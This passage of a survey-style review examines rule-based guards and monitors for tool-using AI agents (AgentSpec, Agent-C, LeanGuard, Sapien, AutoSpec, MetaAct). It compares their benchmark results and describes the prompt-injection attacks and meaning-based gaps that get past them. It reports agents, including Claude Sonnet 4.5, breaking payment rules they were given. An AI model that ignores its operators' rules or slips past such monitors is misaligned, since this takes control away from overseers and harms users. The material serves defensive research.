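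AutoSpec repeatedly looks for sessions that the current rules misclassify. It then uses inductive logic programming, a method of learning logical rules from examples, to find conditions that distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. It uses these conditions to generate possible edits, such as adding an exception, dropping a condition or adding a rule, and keeps the edit that most improves the overall score.

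In Ma and colleagues' running example, a rule flags every script that makes a network call. Nine of the flagged scripts are harmless and install software packages, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The rules also miss a script that sends passwords to an outside computer by an indirect route. AutoSpec therefore adds a rule against reading credentials and contacting an outside computer. Both edits are easy for a person to read and correct, which matters because an attacker could try to use the exception for package managers to get a harmful script past the rules.

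Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 191 sessions in which agents ran code and 100 in which simulated household robots did chores. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe sessions that the rules catch; a perfect score is 1.

| Method | F1, running code | F1, household robots |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's original rules | 0.698 | 0.493 |
| Language model given ten labelled examples | 0.813 | 0.881 |
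| AutoSpec without logic programming | 0.480 | 0.667 |
| Random edits | 0.692 | 0.493 |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 0.933 |

These scores are less reliable than they look. Both of AutoSpec's scores are identical to those on the sessions it learned from, although Ma and colleagues describe the results as coming from unseen sessions. The household figures also cover all 52 unsafe sessions in the collection. For code, the number of unsafe test sessions works out to 38 from the other methods' figures but 48 from AutoSpec's.

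In a separate, more informative test, AutoSpec learned from 70% of the sessions and judged the other 30%. It scored 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. The revised rules missed about one in twelve unsafe code sessions and one in nine unsafe robot sessions, and a fifth of the robot alarms were false. The code results may still overstate its performance, because the language model that wrote the safe examples was told to avoid triggering the security conditions.

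This is useful for maintaining rules, but F1 is a questionable target for safety. AutoSpec will accept an edit that allows a rare catastrophe if the edit removes enough false alarms.

### Learning constraints from failed runs

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learns constraints from an agent's own failures in text-based worlds. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school experiments, an agent measuring a substance must first "focus" on the thermometer. If it focuses on the substance first, the attempt can end immediately.

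MetaAct gives a language model records of failed and successful attempts and asks it to fill in a form. The form offers six kinds of rule, including "do A once before B", "don't repeat an action that changed nothing" and "use only objects relevant to the goal". A fixed program turns the completed form into a guard that removes forbidden actions from the agent's options.

Before using a guard, MetaAct replays old attempts to see what the guard would have blocked. The guard must block at least one action in at least 30% of the failed attempts. It can block no more than 10% of the actions in successful attempts, and no more than 15% of the actions that had an effect in successful or nearly successful ones. If the guard fails this check, MetaAct gives the language model the mistakes and has it try again, for up to three rounds. MetaAct needs successful attempts as well as failures. When Zhao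 and colleagues supplied only failures from WebShop, a simulated online shop, the resulting guard wrongly blocked 61.4% of the successful attempts.

Their best experiment compares telling the agent a rule with enforcing the same rule through a guard. In ScienceWorld, agents broke the rules in 70% of attempts, whether or not the rules were in their instructions. In WebShop, they broke the rules in 39% of attempts with written rules and 40% without. Guards reduced these rates to 0% in ScienceWorld and 1% in WebShop, and raised the average task scores by about 10 and 8 points out of 100, respectively. This is good evidence that a rule in the instructions is a poor substitute for a guard.

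The near-zero rates are unsurprising, since Zhao and colleagues used the same guard to block violations and to count them. The ScienceWorld figure covers only the rules about focusing. In another set of tests, the full system's violation rate averaged 16.7% over three runs.

MetaAct's results against other systems are also mixed. It scored 62.1 in ScienceWorld, well above two other systems that use guards and ahead of AutoGen, the best of its fourteen rivals, at 54.6. But MetaAct's average over three runs was only 50.8, below AutoGen's score. It produced constraints for only 10 of the 30 kinds of ScienceWorld task. It produced none for the household tasks in a third test world, where it tied for the best result.

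These violations are harmless mistakes in doing a task, such as clicking the same button twice. The method could enforce rules against harm if the logs recorded it, but MetaAct could learn from the harm only after it happened.

### An action that is not in the log

SAM learning forbids any action missing from its examples. Juba and colleagues treat such an action as one whose conditions no state can meet, so the file agent can't compress anything until somebody else has done so successfully. The argument for guards requires this default, but a person or an agent with fewer restrictions still has to take the risk of the first attempt.

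AutoSpec allows a new action unless an existing rule fires. Each rule applies to one tool, and AutoSpec's edits never change which one. If the agent gains a tool for sending email, a rule about running code won't fire on it. Ma and colleagues say a designer can add conditions for a new tool, but she also has to write a first rule for it before AutoSpec has anything to revise.

MetaAct's guards also only remove actions, so a new action remains available unless it matches an existing pattern. The rule "Don't repeat an action that changed nothing" could block another attempt to purge a backup after one that had no effect, but no such rule would stop the first successful purge.

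Suppose the company introduces legal holds, and the program marks every file in the old log as not under legal hold. That condition was true in every recorded success, so SAM learning adds it to all the guards. Unlike the hand-written guards, the learned ones therefore forbid deleting or compressing a file under legal hold. They also forbid reading such files until the log shows somebody reading one. But deleting a file under legal hold still succeeds technically, so if an employee does it once by mistake and nobody marks the entry as harmful, the program will drop the condition and let the agent do the same.

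## Rules for language-model agents that use tools

A guard learned from a log can permit an action that works but does harm, so a person must still specify which tool calls are acceptable. The simplest way is to list the tools an agent may use. A tool's guard is then true in every state if the tool is listed and false in every state otherwise.

### A list of allowed tools

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give an example in which a list of allowed tools permits too much. A user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The agent has to read the user's transactions and then send money, so the list must include both tools. The list stops the agent from sending emails, but lets it send any amount to any account. The recipient and amount can't be fixed in advance, because they aren't known until the agent reads the transactions.

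One permanent list also can't suit every request. An agent has to send money to issue a refund, but it shouldn't send any if the user only asked for a summary of her inbox. A separate list for each request avoids this problem, and Tiffany and colleagues had a language model write such lists to compare with their own system.

These lists could also be too strict. In one test, the user asked the agent to carry out an emailed to-do list. The model left the email-sending tool off its list of allowed tools, because the user hadn't mentioned sending anything and an attacker could use the tool to leak data. One of the tasks needed an emailed reply, so the agent failed. A guard that ignores the state could have allowed that reply only by allowing every email.

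### Conditions on a tool call

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one rule, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user before going ahead. Another rule, for a household robot, is triggered by pouring and makes the robot stop if the target is not on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants.

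These action-based rules are written as prohibitions, like the constraints in a social law, so each check is the negation of a guard. AgentSpec allows any tool call that triggers no rule, but the pouring rule forbids the robot to pour water on anything the designer has not listed. A designer can therefore forbid by default only the actions that worry her most.

AgentSpec also lets a designer attach a rule to a change of state. One rule for a self-driving car is triggered by any change of state and checks whether the vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres. If so, the rule sets the distances the car must keep when following, giving way and overtaking. This is closer to the state-based form, because the rule describes a situation and prescribes what to do in it rather than judging a proposed action.

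Wang and colleagues use action triggers mainly for agents that run code or control robots, and triggers from the environment, such as rain or a pedestrian, mainly for cars. This division makes sense because a check when a program proposes to delete a file is usually early enough to prevent harm. A moving car, however, can become unsafe because another driver brakes, and a rule checked only when the car proposes a new action might take effect too late.

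When a rule fires, AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user, have the language model reconsider, or carry out a prescribed action, much as a shield does. Checking a rule on an action uses the current state and the proposed action, while checking a rule on a change of state needs only the new state. The formal definition also gives each check the user's request and the record of earlier steps, so a designer could write rules that depend on those steps, though most of the published examples don't.

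### Rules that look back

Many ordinary business rules depend on what the agent has already done. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop whose customer-service agent must identify a customer before it discusses an order. The paper's system, Agent-C, attaches a rule to the tool that looks up orders. The agent may use this tool only if it has already searched for the customer by email and found somebody, and that person owns the order.

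Agent-C keeps a record of every tool call and its output, which it uses to check the search. The record may not show who owns the order, so the tool's developers supply a small function that looks this up in the shop's database. A similar function supports the rule that a refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card. It compares the agent's proposed method with the one stored with the order.

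Agent-C can also require something to happen later, such as closing a file that the agent has opened. When an agent opens a file, nobody can tell whether it will close it, so Agent-C refuses a call only if no possible continuation would satisfy all the rules. A solver, a program that searches for ways to make logical formulas true, looks for such a continuation. This resembles the test for whether a cart can stay safe for ever, but the solver has no transition model, so it might rely on a later call to close the file even if that call would fail. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C can record an error but can't make the agent close the file.

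Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, also attach rules to tool calls, but they distinguish permits, requirements and prohibitions. Their system allows a call only if all four of these conditions hold:

- At least one permit covers the call.
- Every requirement that applies to the call is true.
- No prohibition that applies to the call is true.
- Every relevant check ran without an error.

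The last condition matters when data are missing. Suppose the shared drive fails to report whether a file is in use. A carelessly written program might treat the missing answer as "no" and delete the file. LeanGuard treats it as an error and blocks the deletion.

One of LeanGuard's rules lets a shop's agent exchange an item only if the customer has confirmed that exact exchange. The agent can use the confirmation only once, for a call with the details the customer confirmed, and only while the database is in the same state as when the customer gave it. If the order changes before the exchange, the agent has to ask again. This reduces the risk Saltzer and Schroeder saw in relying on the result of an earlier check.

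Designers can write rules about whether something was true at the previous relevant event, has happened at least once, or has remained true since some earlier event. They can restrict each of these conditions to a period of time and to one customer or order. In one set of tests, sensitive actions required a confirmation from the last ten minutes. Before a tool runs, LeanGuard also records that it has allowed the call. If a payment tool then fails to reply, the agent can't pay again while nobody knows whether the first payment went through.

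In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service tests, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, many of them because of rules about earlier events. Of the 1,702, 411 broke a rule about order or repetition, usually because the agent had not yet identified the customer or read the relevant record. Two rules that were stricter than the written policies they were based on accounted for 164 of the 411. Another 338 calls would have changed something without the customer's confirmation. A single-step guard could catch such calls only if the state recorded who had been identified and what they had confirmed.

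A physical robot may also need time limits on inaction. For example, it might have to turn off a stove within twenty minutes of turning it on. LeanGuard can measure time, but it checks only proposed tool calls, so it runs no check if the robot does nothing. AgentSpec could respond by turning off the stove if something reports the end of the twenty minutes as a change of state.

### A policy for one task

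Sapien, the system Tiffany and colleagues built, sets rules for each task. Before the agent starts work, a language model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a policy specifying the allowed sequences of tool calls. For the refund, the agent must first read the transactions. It may then send money only to somebody who paid the user in the past week, and only an amount that appears in those transactions. The model writes the policy without reading any emails or web pages, so instructions hidden in them can't affect it.

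The policy can require one call before another, and it can allow a choice between calls, repetition, or overlap between two jobs. Sapien turns the policy into an automaton like the one Schneider used for "No Send after FileRead", except that Sapien also stores what earlier calls returned.

Suppose a user asks the agent to forward Acme's invoice to the accounts department and reply to Bob's question. Each job starts with an inbox search, and the agent can alternate between the jobs. It first searches for "Bob". The policy doesn't prescribe search terms, so this search could belong to either job, and Sapien tracks both possibilities. The agent then searches for "Acme". Either the first search was for the invoice and the second for Bob's question, or the other way round.

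Next, the agent proposes to forward message 9. Sapien checks whether message 9 is Acme's invoice in the results of the search assigned to that job. The check passes only if the second search was for the invoice, so Sapien discards the other possibility. From then on, it checks the reply to Bob against the results of the first search.

Sapien in effect uses a state-based specification. Its state consists of the agent's progress through the policy and the stored results, and this state determines which calls are allowed next. The agent may not make any call that the policy leaves out. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could show the agent only the tools it can use at that moment, which would make Sapien a preemptive shield.

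Some requests don't contain enough information to write a complete policy in advance. If the user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", Sapien at first permits only fetching the list. A language model then writes the rest of the policy from the list's contents. Anybody who can edit the list can therefore influence what the agent may do, but the user has chosen to follow the list whatever it contains.

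### Eight rules for 199 tools

AgentSpec and Agent-C need a new rule whenever a new tool could do harm that the existing rules don't cover. Sapien avoids some of this work because its language model reads the current tool descriptions for each request. LeanGuard was also tested with a method that describes effects instead and uses the same eight rules for all 199 tools in seven kinds of application.

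A person reviews each tool's "contract", which specifies its arguments and its effects, such as reading a record or placing a trade. One of the eight rules requires the agent to have explicit permission for every effect. The reviewer of a new tool therefore has to describe what it does, but not decide when each customer should be able to use it. This is similar to deriving a guard from a state constraint, except that LeanGuard compares effects with a list of permissions and doesn't calculate which states might follow.

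Some tools' effects were impossible to describe. LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine what they would do, and 2,728 of these were general shell commands. It also stopped 835 orders to buy or sell shares at the market price. Such orders are normal to a broker, but they don't specify a price, so LeanGuard couldn't check them against a spending limit.

### How the systems performed

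Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on code, robots and cars. For code, they gave an agent 750 risky requests in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Wang and colleagues then reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 run because those programs were harmless.

Of the 89 programs that the rules did not flag, 58 came from two categories in which the code did not contain the fault the agent had been asked to produce. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. This is good evidence that AgentSpec can express suitable rules. It is weaker evidence that a designer would think of them before anything went wrong, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks.

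In the robot tests, an unguarded agent completed between 0% and 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the kind of hazard. With AgentSpec it completed none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. For the driving tests, Wang and colleagues took eight scenarios and their rules from an earlier project. The guarded cars complied with the rules in every run.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer dealing with a shop or an airline. The benchmark has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, and they added 17 scenarios of each kind in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. They compared Agent-C with unguarded agents, with AgentSpec, and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether an agent is following a written policy.

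With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the shop results were:

| Safeguard | Followed the rules | Completed the task within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Agent-C's design guarantees that it never executes a call that breaks its formal rules, so its perfect score on following the rules is less impressive than it looks. The second column is more informative, but it also favours guarded agents, because an unguarded agent gets no credit for completing a task if it broke a rule along the way. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks with the same model, at 38.7% against 35.8%. Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for AgentSpec themselves, and AgentSpec's inventors might have written better ones.

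Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released in 2025, was the clearest example of a model breaking rules it had been given. Its instructions required refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. When a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account, the unguarded model tried to send it there. It followed the rules in only 24% of the 17 shop scenarios in which customers wanted something forbidden, compared with 93% of ordinary shop tasks. In MetaAct's experiments, written instructions were also a poor substitute for a guard.

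Sankar and colleagues used τ²-bench, a later version of the same benchmark, with 278 tasks and five Qwen models. Unguarded agents made 33 forbidden calls that took effect, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With LeanGuard, no forbidden call ran, which again follows from the design. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 70.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on shop tasks alone, the completion rate fell from 73.9% to 66.0%.

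Sankar and colleagues had a language model compare each conversation with the original written policy, to look for problems that their formal rules might have missed. The model flagged 9.7% of the unguarded conversations and 6.5% of the guarded ones. Some of these flags were mistakes. For example, the model objected to 18 activations of mobile roaming because it had no access to the records showing that the customer was abroad. Others revealed real gaps in the formal rules. For example, nobody had written a rule for the policy's limit on the total amount of data a customer could add.

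Another test of LeanGuard used DTap, a collection of ordinary tasks and attacks. Some attacks give the agent malicious instructions directly, and others place them in material it reads. With LeanGuard, the success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for direct attacks and from 22.3% to 3.8% for indirect ones. These figures exclude about 10% of the episodes without LeanGuard and 14% of those with it, which could not be scored, often because a conversation had become too long.

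Tiffany and colleagues evaluated Sapien by assuming that an attacker had complete control of the agent and checking whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They used 949 combinations of a task and an attack from AgentDojo, a set of 97 mostly short tasks. Depending on the language model, Sapien's policies ruled out the attack in 93% to 95% of these combinations, and lists of allowed tools did so in 83% to 87%.

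The difference was larger on Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks and was tested with 212 attacks. Sapien ruled out 64.6% of the attacks, and lists ruled out 32.4%. Many of these attacks used tools that the agent needed for the task, like the money transfer in the refund example, so a list could not block them.

### Comparing the systems

| | AgentSpec | Agent-C | Sapien | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
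| What a rule applies to | a tool call, a change of state or the end of a task | a tool call, often in relation to another | the sequence of calls in one task | a tool call |
| What it can read | the request, current state, proposed action and earlier steps | arguments, earlier calls and their outputs, facts from the tools | arguments, earlier calls and their outputs | arguments, a snapshot of the database, earlier events, confirmations and time |
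| Who writes it | an expert or a language model | an expert or a language model | a language model, for each request | a language model, with corrections by people |
| Calls that no rule mentions | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Main result, without and with the system | hazardous robot tasks completed: 0–79%, then 0% | shop conversations that broke a rule: 62%, then 0% | Toolathlon attacks ruled out: 0%, then 65% | customer conversations with a forbidden change: 2%, then 0% |
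| Tasks completed, without and with the system | safe robot tasks: 59%, then 54% | shop tasks within the rules: 26%, then 53% | Toolathlon tasks: within 4% of an unguarded agent | customer tasks: 73%, then 71% |
| Extra work | milliseconds per check | 480 seconds per task instead of 333 | 679 seconds per task instead of 548 | proofs only when somebody builds the policy |

The main results can't be used to rank the four systems. AgentSpec's and Agent-C's figures are based on what agents did, while Sapien's figure is based on what a completely hijacked agent could have done. A policy might permit an attack that no real agent would carry out, so Sapien's 65% doesn't mean that 35% of attacks would succeed in practice.

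Even the two customer-service results measure different things. Unguarded agents broke Agent-C's rules in 62% of shop conversations but made a forbidden change in only 2% of conversations in the LeanGuard tests. Kamath and colleagues count any breach of the rules, including looking up an order before identifying the customer. Sankar and colleagues count only calls that ran and changed something, and they couldn't check afterwards whether the customer had confirmed a change. The two studies also tested different models.

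LeanGuard's comparison with two other guards has a similar problem. ToolSafe has a language model judge individual tool calls, and Progent checks them against written conditions. Forbidden changes occurred in 1.6% of conversations with ToolSafe, 2.6% with Progent and 2.0% with no guard. No difference from the unguarded agents was statistically significant. Sankar and colleagues also used LeanGuard's own rules to define a forbidden change, so LeanGuard was certain to score zero.

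### After a refusal

Refusing a call is useful only if the agent can then do something better. LeanGuard can return the rule the agent broke and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. Agents given this information met the missing requirement and then carried out the action in 48 cases, compared with 34 when LeanGuard reported only that the call had not run.

Sankar and colleagues also developed a program that repairs refused calls by changing their details. For example, if an agent proposes a refund to the wrong account, the program can substitute the original payment method and prove that LeanGuard would permit the new call. Of 1,613 refusals, 252 were due to wrong details, and the program found a permitted alternative for 88 of these. It usually took about two milliseconds. They have run it only on records of finished conversations, so nobody yet knows how much it would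 help a working agent.

Refusals reduced success on ordinary tasks much more on DTap, where the agents had permission to read records but not to change them. Their success fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecommunications, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, success hardly changed (75.1% without LeanGuard and 75.3% with it), while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In travel, finance and law, guarded agents completed no ordinary tasks at all. The results against attacks in those fields are therefore little evidence of how well a policy that lets agents do their jobs would stop attacks.

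Agents solved 1,918 ordinary cases without LeanGuard but failed them with it. In 992 of these, about half, LeanGuard had refused to register a patient because one permission was missing. This supports Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that people quickly notice a mistake that causes refusals. It also shows how much harm such a mistake could do with real patients before somebody corrects it.

Sapien's agents handled refusals better on Toolathlon's long tasks than on AgentDojo's short ones. On Toolathlon, they recovered from 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, they made an allowed call after only 17 of 54 refusals. Sapien had usually refused the only call that could complete the task, such as changing a payment.

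Writing a policy for each request is also slow. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it took an average of 148 seconds per Toolathlon task. The policy then helped agents finish in fewer steps, about 20% fewer on tasks where agents succeeded both with and without Sapien. On the short AgentDojo tasks, writing the policy took around two-thirds of the total time.

### Conditions that depend on meaning

A program can easily check that an email is going to Alice, but not that it faithfully summarises a document. Of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon involved such questions of meaning. The harm was usually in something the agent wrote, such as a false recommendation in a file it had permission to create.

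Sapien can use a second language model to answer a narrow question, such as whether an email summarises a given document. The answer can only add a restriction. If the model wrongly approves the email, the agent can still only send it to Alice, and can't send money or delete files. In their security tests, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker could fool this model every time, so these checks didn't count towards Sapien's measured security.

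Harm can also occur without a tool call. With LeanGuard in place, 289 of the DTap attacks still succeeded, although it had not allowed the agent to change anything in any of them. The harm was in what the agent told the user, such as a wrong bill or a manipulated diagnosis. A designer could treat a reply as an action and attach a guard to it, and AgentSpec already has a trigger for the end of a task. But the guard would have to check whether a diagnosis was honest, which is the same difficulty.

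### Facts the monitor cannot see

A monitor can apply its rules correctly to false information. LeanGuard comes with a proof that its program makes exactly the decisions its formal rules require. The proof doesn't cover the software that reads the company's database or turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the customer-service tests, a language model wrote these records and sometimes made mistakes. One recorded approval left out the customer's limit on the payment.

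Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data while the agent is working. This is unrealistic for the file agent's shared drive. Sapien assumes that tools behave as their documentation describes. A designer would have to establish this separately for tools from an unfamiliar server.

### Mistakes in the rules

Language models can write rules that look precise but don't fit the data. One of Sapien's policies required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", the name the user had given, but the database listed it as "London Luxury", so Sapien blocked the right booking. Other policies were too loose. On Toolathlon, a tighter policy that Sapien's policy language could express would have prevented 16% of the attacks that Sapien permitted. Often the model had specified which folder the agent could write to but not which file, which left other files in that folder exposed.

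Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write AgentSpec rules from a few examples. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and about 71% of the hazardous robot tasks, and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Current models would probably do better, but using these rules without reviewing them would have left serious gaps.

Kamath and colleagues got better results when Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's written policy into Agent-C rules. Agents using these rules followed the policy in every test and completed 42.1% of tasks, the same as with rules written by hand. However, the shop's policy was clear and detailed, which makes it easier to translate than a general instruction to avoid harm.

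Hand-written rules can also differ from the policy they are meant to express. The shop's policy allows refunds to "an existing gift card", meaning one already in the customer's account. The rule that Kamath and colleagues give for Agent-C accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name and doesn't check whose card it is. Another part of the system might catch the mistake, but Agent-C's guarantee covers only the rule as written.
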